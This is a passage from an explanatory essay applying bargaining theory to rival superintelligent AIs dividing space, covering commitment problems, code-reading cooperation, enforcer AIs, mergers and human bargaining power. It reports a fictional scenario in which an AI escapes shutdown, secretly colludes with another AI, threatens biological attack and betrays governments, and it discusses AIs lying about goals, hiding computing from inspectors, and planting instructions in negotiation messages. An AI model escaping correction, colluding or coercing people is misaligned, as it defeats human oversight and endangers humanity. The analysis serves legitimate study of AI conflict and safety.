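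A first-strike advantage causes a similar problem. Suppose that A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.45 if B did, and that each side again loses a tenth of the prize's value by fighting. A will refrain from attacking only if it gets at least 0.65 of the prize, but B will refrain only if A gets no more than 0.55, so no division satisfies both. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. The prospect of future dealings does not help, because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly is killed.

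Some concessions also make the other side stronger. Fearon showed that states can still avoid war if small concessions bring only small changes in strength. Powell adds that a concession can cause a war if it suddenly changes the odds of winning, as giving up a mountain pass might. Two AIs could probably trade ordinary asteroids without much danger. They would find it much harder to bargain over the only factory that made advanced chips, or over the orbits closest to the Sun, from which one AI could shade the other's collectors.

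Even with stable odds, the rivals may prefer war to peace if peace requires each to stay armed forever. Suppose that each owns half of a prize worth 100 and uses 15 for weapons, which leaves 35. If an even fight would destroy 20 and leave the winner with no one to arm against, fighting is worth half of 80, or 40, on average. Powell regards this as a distinct cause of war. It would be a serious problem for a bargain that had to last as long as the Sun.

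### Inspection and limits on growth

The rivals could keep the odds from shifting by agreeing not to grow, or to grow at the same rate. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein recommends a cap on increases in AI capabilities for this reason, although he is writing about war between AIs and people.

A cap is only as reliable as the inspections used to check it. If all declared industry stopped growing while a hidden factory complex one percent as large doubled in size every month, the hidden complex would be larger within seven months. Inspectors would have to search both Earth and the asteroids every few weeks. They would also learn where the other side's defences were weak, so each AI would have a reason to keep them out even if it was hiding nothing forbidden.

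### Programs that depend on each other's code

Superintelligences might be able to show each other the programs that make their decisions, which governments cannot do. *Program equilibrium*, a term from 2004 work by the economist and computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, describes a pair of programs that can read each other before they act, where neither owner would gain by replacing its own program. The idea is older than the term, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the simplest version to papers from the 1980s.

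*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) uses a program called IsMeBot to show how players that can read each other's code can cooperate. Two players meet once in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Defecting always raises a player's own score by 1 and lowers the other's by 2. IsMeBot cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else instead gets at most 1, because the opponent's IsMeBot defects. Both players therefore keep the program, even though nobody could punish them later for switching.

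This could solve A's problem with B. A could adopt a program that kept giving B resources worth 30 units as long as B's program did not attack, and B could read A's program before deciding whether to fight. A's growing strength would then not matter, because A would already have settled how to use it.

IsMeBot is too fragile for this, since adding a comment to one copy of the code makes the other defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) presents programs that, like MIRI's FairBot, cooperate based on proofs about what the opponent will do, so the two sides need not use the same code. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) reports that the various proof-based programs cooperate with each other even when the players choose different designs.

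It is harder to prove which code is running. B can read a peaceful program and prove that it would never attack, but A may be controlling its weapons with a different program, or may replace the peaceful one next year. B would have to inspect A's computers, or help build them, and make sure no weapon took orders from any other machine. Proofs are also much easier for a program a few lines long than for a neural network with trillions of parameters.

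Current language models can already play such games in a simple form. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had models submit programs instead of moves, and each side could read the other's code. Some of the strategies that emerged were cooperative and some were deceptive, so open code evidently does not stop a player from trying to mislead its reader. However, the games were small and the experimenters enforced the payoffs, so no player had to prove that the program it submitted was the one it would actually run.

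Binding promises can also cause a war. Take again the case in which A would win with probability 0.6 and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting. A could reasonably demand 0.65 of the prize and B 0.4, since both demands fall within the range of possible deals, but together they add up to 1.05. If each AI has already bound itself to fight for its demand, neither can back down when it discovers the other's.

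Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, argues that high capability may not be enough to keep AI systems out of conflicts that leave all of them worse off. Clifton distinguishes these from conflicts that harm humans but not the AIs. The distinction matters because Fearon's range of deals is only as wide as the losses that the AIs themselves want to avoid. A war on Earth could kill every human and still destroy less than a billionth of what the winner would eventually own. If neither AI cared about the deaths, they would have almost nothing to gain from peace, and a tiny disagreement about their chances of winning could start the war.

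### A scenario in which three AIs divide space

The rivals might instead build another AI to enforce their deal. Three AIs do this in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), AI Futures Project's fictional account of 2027 and the years after.

Agent-4, built by an American company, has goals of its own and escapes before the US government can shut it down. Deep-2, the leading Chinese system, secretly works with it. A third system, Elara-3, comes from another American company and has goals that largely match its makers'. Agent-4 offers itself to governments that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen begin to use it. It gains control of many of these governments' weapons, but it and Deep-2 still estimate that they have only a 10 percent chance of taking over the world. They cannot wait, because the United States has far more computing power and will soon make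 Elara-3 much stronger than they are.

They are therefore in B's position, with their chance of winning about to fall. After an Iranian drone attack on an American company's data centre fails to start a wider war, they contact Elara-3 directly. They threaten to use the conventional and biological weapons they have gathered, and offer to leave Earth alone in exchange for a share of everything else. The three agree that Deep-2 will get 50 percent of space and Agent-4 25 percent, while Elara-3 will manage the remaining 25 percent for the United States and its allies.

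To enforce this, they design a new AI called Consensus-1. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and these must be new chips that can run nothing else, which take nearly a year to make. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the chips that stay on. They hope hidden computers make up less than 5 percent of the original total, though even 5 percent would be half as much as everything still running legally. The economy suffers badly, but the pause stops the shift in power that would otherwise have made Agent-4 and Deep-2 fight. Auditors then get tamper-resistant devices that show whether a server is training AI. This lets governments restore the connections and gradually bring the data centres back online, although AI development remains banned. Once Consensus-1 is in place, a "speed limit"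 on AI development replaces the ban, and humans and AIs go to space over the following decades.

The division gives Elara-3, the strongest side, a surprisingly small share of 25 percent of space. If Elara-3 would still have won a war with probability 0.9, it does better by settling only if it counts the war itself as a loss equal to at least 65 percent of space. The AI Futures Project explains that Elara-3 dislikes gambling and hates the death and destruction a war would bring. Its concern for people makes it more willing to settle, but also lets its opponents demand more.

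The people behind the scenario have doubts about it. Daniel Kokotajlo finds the sequence of events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", and suggests that the United States might have kept racing and won, or that a world war might have followed. He takes the scenario seriously partly because similar events often occur in his group's war games. The scenario's main author thinks the deal could just as plausibly collapse, and chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to work out. Even in this version, the AIs are not completely sure that Consensus-1 has the goals they tried to give it.

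The author also tried an ending without Consensus-1, and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but had trouble with both. The author could not tell whether this revealed something about the world or only a lack of imagination. The story is a scenario rather than evidence, and the war games are weak evidence because human players have to guess what the AIs would do. The story does list in detail what an enforcer would require, including the months in which the rivals must trust much cruder methods.

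### Oil producers and AI negotiators

Oil fields provide better evidence of how often rivals reach agreements that would benefit them all. When several companies drill into the same field, each has a reason to pump before the others, much like the countries in the fish war. They could avoid this race by letting one operator run the field and sharing the profits. Libecap and Wiggins (1985) found in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* that companies often failed to do so. As late as 1975, only 38 percent of Oklahoma's oil and 20 percent of Texas's came from fields under a single operator.

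The companies disagreed mainly about shares. Each knew more than the others about the oil under its own land, and each preferred a formula that favoured its own wells. Agreements were more common in Wyoming. Much of the oil there was on federal land, and the government encouraged companies to agree before they drilled, when nobody yet knew who had the best sites.

These companies had no commitment problem, since courts could enforce a contract, but they still failed to agree. Rival AIs could probably survey an asteroid more accurately than a company in the 1930s could survey an oil field, which would remove some of the disagreement about shares, but they would have no court to enforce a deal. The Wyoming fields suggest that rival AIs should agree on how to divide resources before they know who will benefit.

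Experiments with AI negotiators have mostly tested whether they can reach a deal, which is easier than keeping one. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that then bargained with each other more than 100,000 times. Agents with a warm manner tended to get better results. Some entrants also tried to manipulate the other side's model, for example by planting instructions in a message. The agents could not attack each other, and neither side grew stronger during the talks, so the results provide little evidence about whether powerful AIs would keep their agreements.

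### Grabbing resources before the deal

An AI that expects a bargain may hurry more to claim resources than one that expects none. Suppose two AIs each hold 1 percent of the solar system and expect to sign an agreement next year dividing all of it in proportion to what each holds when they sign. If one of them claims another half a percent before then, it will hold 1.5 percent to its rival's 1 percent and receive 60 percent of the total instead of 50, a gain of ten percentage points from a claim of half a point.

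Both AIs can spend resources on claims to get a larger share, but then neither gains anything. If those resources were lost and shares were proportional to spending, each AI would keep spending more until it had used up a quarter of the solar system, as in the contest for the second galaxy. Each would be left with a quarter instead of a half. Signing the agreement would stop the race, but the expectation of it would already have made the race worse.

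This could harm humans, since their mines and power stations would also count as holdings. An AI might seize them in the last weeks before a deal, even if it had no use for them, to increase its share of everything else.

A cut-off date avoids a rush to claim resources if the date has already passed. The AIs could agree to divide the solar system according to what each held last January and ignore any later claims. A future date would only make the rush happen sooner. American fisheries managers face a similar problem when they plan to limit access to a fishery, because boats may hurry in to establish a catch record. The managers therefore announce a "control date" and warn that anyone who starts fishing after it may not qualify for access.

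The cut-off rule needs reliable records and confidence that nobody will later move the date. It also has to produce a division that both sides still prefer to war. If two AIs held equal amounts last January, but one could now win a war with probability 0.8 and lose only the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting, it would want at least 70 percent and would reject an equal split. Each AI would therefore still have a reason to build weapons and factories before the deal, even without a rush to claim asteroids, unless growth or arms were also limited.

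The agreement could protect human property more simply by counting everything that people owned on the cut-off date as theirs, so that an AI would gain no larger share by seizing it. However, the AIs would have to want that clause, or humans would have to be strong enough to insist on it.

### Whether humans get a seat

In Fearon's model, a side gets a share because the others would lose something by fighting it. Suppose humans had no chance of defeating the AIs but could inflict damage worth a millionth of the solar system. The AIs should be willing to give up as much as a millionth to avoid the fight. That is about 2,200 times the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. But people who expected to die in a war they could not win might accept almost nothing. Humans could end up anywhere between these limits, and the AIs would probably negotiate better.

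If humans could do no damage, the AIs would have no reason to bargain with them. Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power because he thinks that models of bargaining do not apply to much stronger AIs, just as they do not apply to people who step on anthills. Humans would therefore have the most influence early, while AIs still needed human factories and human permission. But humans would also be in B's position then, because the AIs could promise them a generous share and take it back once the balance of power had shifted.

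Enemies sometimes limit a war by sparing something they both have, such as cities or civilians. Goldstein also points out that an AI may have neither, so a rule that spared human cities would protect only one side. Two rival AIs might naturally spare each other's data centres, but have no similar reason to spare the people living nearby. He suggests giving AIs territory of their own, or a role in democratic politics, so that humans and AIs have more in common to protect.

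A government could take part in the negotiations and still lose out. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States, China and a handful of other countries sign an arms control treaty that Consensus-1 will enforce, but only top US officials know that the treaty will also divide up space. China's leaders sign unaware of this and later lose power because the AIs they trusted have betrayed them. Elara-3 represents the United States and its allies in the negotiations, and nobody represents the rest of humanity.

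Humans might still do better under a bargain than in a race, even if they had no part in making it. One AI's restraint cannot save them in a race, because another AI can take whatever it leaves. But an AI that cares about people can bargain for Earth as part of its share, and the others may agree if they have no special use for the planet. It would also need them to leave a gap in their solar collectors so that sunlight reaches Earth, and to keep their heavy industry away.

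The other AIs would lose almost nothing by letting Earth keep its sunlight, but they might want a lot in return for its rock. Earth contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so an AI entitled to a quarter of the total would have to give up something else to keep Earth whole, perhaps some of its own share of sunlight or its claims on other stars. The others could also ask for much more than the planet was worth to them, because they would know how much it wanted to protect the people there.

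## Rivalry ended by merger

Rival AIs could also build a single successor that pursues a combination of their goals, give it everything they own, and shut themselves down. Under a treaty, each AI keeps its own factories and weapons and can break the deal later, but after a merger no separate party remains to do so.

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two companies. Companies that trade must haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss good deals because each hides information from the other. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the merged company must monitor managers and workers whose interests differ from its owners'. AIs that merged would not need this permanent monitoring, because their successor would have the goals they built into it. They would have to check those goals only once, during construction, which Dai thinks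 would be much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, three AIs build an enforcer, Consensus-1, but continue to exist themselves, so the arrangement falls between a treaty and a merger.

### How to combine two sets of goals

The partners should want an efficient plan for the successor, one that nobody could change to give one partner more without giving another less. Economists call such a plan *Pareto-optimal*. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 shows what these plans look like when the partners share the same beliefs. As Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, explain, an efficient plan maximizes the expected value of

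w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B

U_A and U_B measure how well the outcome satisfies each AI's goals, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that never changes.

The proof is mostly geometry. Each possible plan is a point on a graph, with A's expected satisfaction on one axis and B's on the other. Because the successor can choose between two plans at random, the points form a shape without dents. Efficient plans lie on its outer edge. At every point of that edge, a straight line touches the shape without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

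If each AI's satisfaction is the logarithm of its share of the solar system, as in the fish war example, the successor maximizes w ln(x) + (1 − w) ln(1 − x), where x is A's share and w is the weight on A's satisfaction. The maximum is at x = w, so a weight of 0.6 gives A 60 percent.

The theorem does not determine which weights the partners should choose. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) points out that a plan that serves only one player is also efficient. The weights depend on what each partner could get by refusing to merge. If refusing is worth as much to A as a guaranteed 50 percent of the solar system, and to B as a guaranteed 30 percent, then A's weight in this example must lie between 0.5 and 0.7. The partners can negotiate where in that range it should be, as they would the terms of a treaty.

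### Partners that expect different things

If two AIs disagree about whether aliens are nearby or whether a new kind of reactor will work, fixed weights are no longer efficient. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets 20 units of satisfaction from half a cake and 30 from a whole one. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 units, compared with 20 from an equal split. Both therefore prefer this rule, even though neither cares about the colour. A robot with fixed weights could not follow it.

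Critch proves that an efficient successor must multiply each partner's weight by the probability that partner assigned to what the successor then observes. Suppose A and B start with weights of 0.5 each, and A gives some event a probability of 0.8 while B gives it 0.2. If the event happens, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, a ratio of 4 to 1. If it does not happen, the ratio is 1 to 4.

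If each AI's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its share, A therefore ends up with either 80 or 20 percent of the solar system. Each AI thinks it will probably get the larger share, and values this arrangement as highly as a guaranteed 61 percent. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent that shifts its weights in this way and studied it in a small simulated environment, where it did not have to persuade anyone to hand over power.

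If A won ten such bets in a row, its weight would be about a million times B's. Real disagreements would probably shift the weights less, because the successor also updates each partner's beliefs as evidence comes in, so their predictions grow more alike. If A had been certain of the correct theory from the start and B had given it a 1 percent chance, all the evidence could raise A's weight relative to B's by a factor of at most 100. But a partner that gave no chance to something that then happened would lose all its weight.

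Critch assumes that each partner knows what the other believes and still sees no reason to change its mind. An AI that knew its partner had evidence it lacked would want to see that evidence, and might give up some of its weight in exchange. If the AIs pooled all their evidence before merging, they might have few disagreements left to bet on.

### Why AIs might merge more easily than people

An AI might be able to copy its goals into a new machine. People cannot combine their brains, and when two countries unite, their citizens keep many of their old loyalties. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that AIs will probably be able to cooperate more easily and on a larger scale than humans can, for example by merging.

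A companion post, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, makes an argument that applies even to AIs whose goals nobody can write down as a formula. Large companies can spread their fixed costs over more sales, but the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, so companies eventually stop growing. If all the workers were copies of one AI serving the same person, they would have no reason to shirk or hide information from each other, and most of that cost would disappear. Dai thinks some countries might therefore put their whole economy under one AI and outcompete countries that did not.

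That could push small AIs to join large ones, but it gives two large rivals less reason to merge, since each can already fill its own territory with copies of itself. A merger would mainly save them duplicated research and weapons. In the earlier example of an armed peace, each side owned resources worth 50 and used 15 for arms, so a merger would free 30 percent of the total.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a stolen copy of Agent-4 joins with Deep-1, an earlier version of the Chinese system Deep-2, in what the project likens to a corporate merger. They form a group of hundreds of thousands of copies of both systems and spread it throughout the Chinese company's operations. Each system keeps its own goals, but they cooperate because neither can seize power without the other. The arrangement therefore lasts only as long as they need each other. Deep-2 later gets twice Agent-4's share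 of space because it has more computing power and a stronger government behind it.

### What could prevent a merger

An AI could lie about its goals. For example, it could claim to want Earth when it had no use for it, then ask for something in return for giving it up. Critch also expects partners to exaggerate how well they would do without a deal. Lying would be harder if the AIs could read each other's goals directly, but an AI could still change its goals to more demanding ones before the others read them.

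The successor might also have the wrong goals. As in the earlier war example, suppose fighting would be worth 50 to A and 30 to B out of a total of 100, and that a faulty successor would leave both with nothing. If the chance of a fault is above 20 percent, the merger is worth less than 80 in total, so at least one of them would rather fight. The original AIs would no longer exist to correct the mistake after a merger, whereas an AI that noticed a problem under a treaty could still react.

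A merger could solve the commitment problem because it permanently fixes the weaker AI's weight in the successor. In the example where A's chance of winning was about to rise, a successor could guarantee B the 30 out of 100 that A could not credibly promise. But delay improves A's position, so A has a reason to drag out the talks, and B has a reason to attack if the successor takes too long to build.

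Handing over power is also risky, because an AI that gives up its weapons first depends on its partner to follow. The AIs could transfer factories and weapons in small, equal steps at sites that both can inspect, although a hidden arsenal would defeat this. Dai suggests that groups of AIs could instead rewrite themselves to share one goal while a trusted third party checks the result. When only two groups remain, there is no third party to check the result, so the process might stop there. Humans would then face two very large groups of AIs whose rivalry with each other could make them act hastily.

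Some goals also combine badly. Suppose A wants as many paperclips as possible, B wants as many staples as possible, and a tonne of metal makes the same number of either. The successor makes only paperclips if their weight is 0.51, and only staples if it is 0.49. The partners could agree on equal weights and add a rule for dividing the metal. Critch suggests changing the goals very slightly instead. For instance, each extra paperclip could count for a little less than the one before. Neither method helps if A wants to dismantle Earth and B wants to preserve it whole, or if each wants to be the one in charge.

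A *corrigible* AI, one that humans can shut down or modify, may have particular difficulty finding a merger partner. In *Strategic implications*, Dai argues that it could not merge with an AI that refuses human control, because the successor could not both accept and refuse shutdown. Corrigible AIs might therefore have to compete against a bloc of AIs that humans do not control.

These obstacles make a merger most plausible between AIs of similar strength that expect to stay equal and want different things from the solar system. An AI that mainly wants sunlight could merge quite easily with one that mainly wants rock.

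### Whether the merged AI would be patient

If all the rivals merged, they would no longer rush for fear of losing. But if some of them simply preferred to have things sooner, that preference would become part of the merged system's goals.

*Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2005) analyses a group whose members discount the future at different rates and divide a given income efficiently. The impatient members take more of it early, and the patient ones take more later. At any moment, the group's discount rate is an average of its members' rates, with more weight on members who are less bothered by changes in their consumption. Under the common assumption that such changes bother people less as they grow richer, the group's rate falls over time towards that of its most patient member.

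The table applies this to a merged AI with two partners, one that discounts the future at 20 percent a year and one that discounts it at 5 percent. Income stays constant, both partners have logarithmic satisfaction, and they begin with equal shares.

| Year | Share spent on the impatient partner's goals | Merged AI's discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 32% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 18% | 7.7% |
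| 20 | 5% | 5.7% |
| 50 | 0.06% | 5.0% |

The merged AI is at first less patient than the patient partner would be alone, but later it becomes almost exactly as patient. Unfortunately for humans, the impatient period comes while much of its industry may still be on Earth. If factories double every month, even the impatient partner would rather build more of them than use resources for its final goals, but it would object to anything that slowed this growth. By its own reckoning, a month's delay to all its plans would reduce their value by about 1.7 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for the patient partner.

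Gollier and Zeckhauser assume that the members can commit to their plan at the start. This would be difficult under a treaty, because after 50 years the impatient AI would have almost no income left and might fight for more. A merged AI would have no separate member to fight, but it would still have to keep to the original plan. If it recalculated in year 50 with the original weights, it would start by giving the impatient goals half of everything again.

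An AI that bargained on behalf of humans could harm their descendants by copying human impatience. Gollier and Zeckhauser cite a study in which people's discount rates ranged from 0 to 70 percent a year. If humans discounted the future at 5 percent a year and the other partner at 1 percent, an efficient plan that began with equal shares would reduce the human share to less than 2 percent after a century and about 0.03 percent after two.

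A guaranteed minimum would prevent this. In another of Gollier and Zeckhauser's examples, each member needs a certain amount to survive. The patient member lives on that amount at first and the impatient member lives on it later, but neither ever gets less. An AI acting for humans could insist that the successor treat a liveable Earth as such a minimum.

### What weight humans would receive

Humans who can neither help nor harm the AIs would have no more influence over a merger than over a treaty. Harsanyi's theorem gives them no weight, because it covers only the goals of those who take part. A successor that gave humans no weight would dismantle Earth for even the smallest gain.

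A merger would also remove the protection that Hanson hopes humans could get from sharing laws with AIs. Dai argues in *Strategic implications* that merged AIs would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves, so there would be no laws for humans to share.

A single partner that cared about humans could protect them at little loss to the others. Suppose each partner's satisfaction is measured from 0 to 1, and the friendly partner's counts for only 1 percent in the successor's decisions. Letting Earth keep its share of sunlight would lower the satisfaction of the other partners, who want that sunlight, by about half a billionth. The successor would leave it alone if doing so raised the friendly partner's satisfaction by more than about 45 billionths. After a complete merger, no rival would be left to take what the successor spared.

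If the other partners cared only about rock from the inner planets, the same weight would not save the whole Earth, which contains about half of that rock. The friendly partner might then have to settle for keeping people alive somewhere else.

The partner could also lose influence by losing bets about the future. If it lost ten bets at 4 to 1, the successor would spare Earth's sunlight only if the partner valued that sunlight at nearly 5 percent of its total satisfaction, instead of 45 billionths. The partner could avoid this by making Earth's safety a fixed condition that no bet can change, although it might have to give up something else in return.

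Humans would do better with a weight of their own in the merged AI's goals. Even a weight of one millionth would be enough to keep Earth's sunlight if people valued that sunlight at more than about 0.05% of everything they wanted, as they surely would. As with a treaty, humans could get this weight most easily early on, while they still control the AIs. Critch imagines a merger of this kind, in which two countries build one AI together instead of racing to build two.

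An early merger could protect humans better than an early treaty, because the weight the merged AI gave to human interests would not depend on humans remaining strong. But humans would have to make sure that this weight was built into the successor. If they relied on the AIs to check, the AIs could leave it out, and humans might have nothing left to bargain with by the time anyone noticed.
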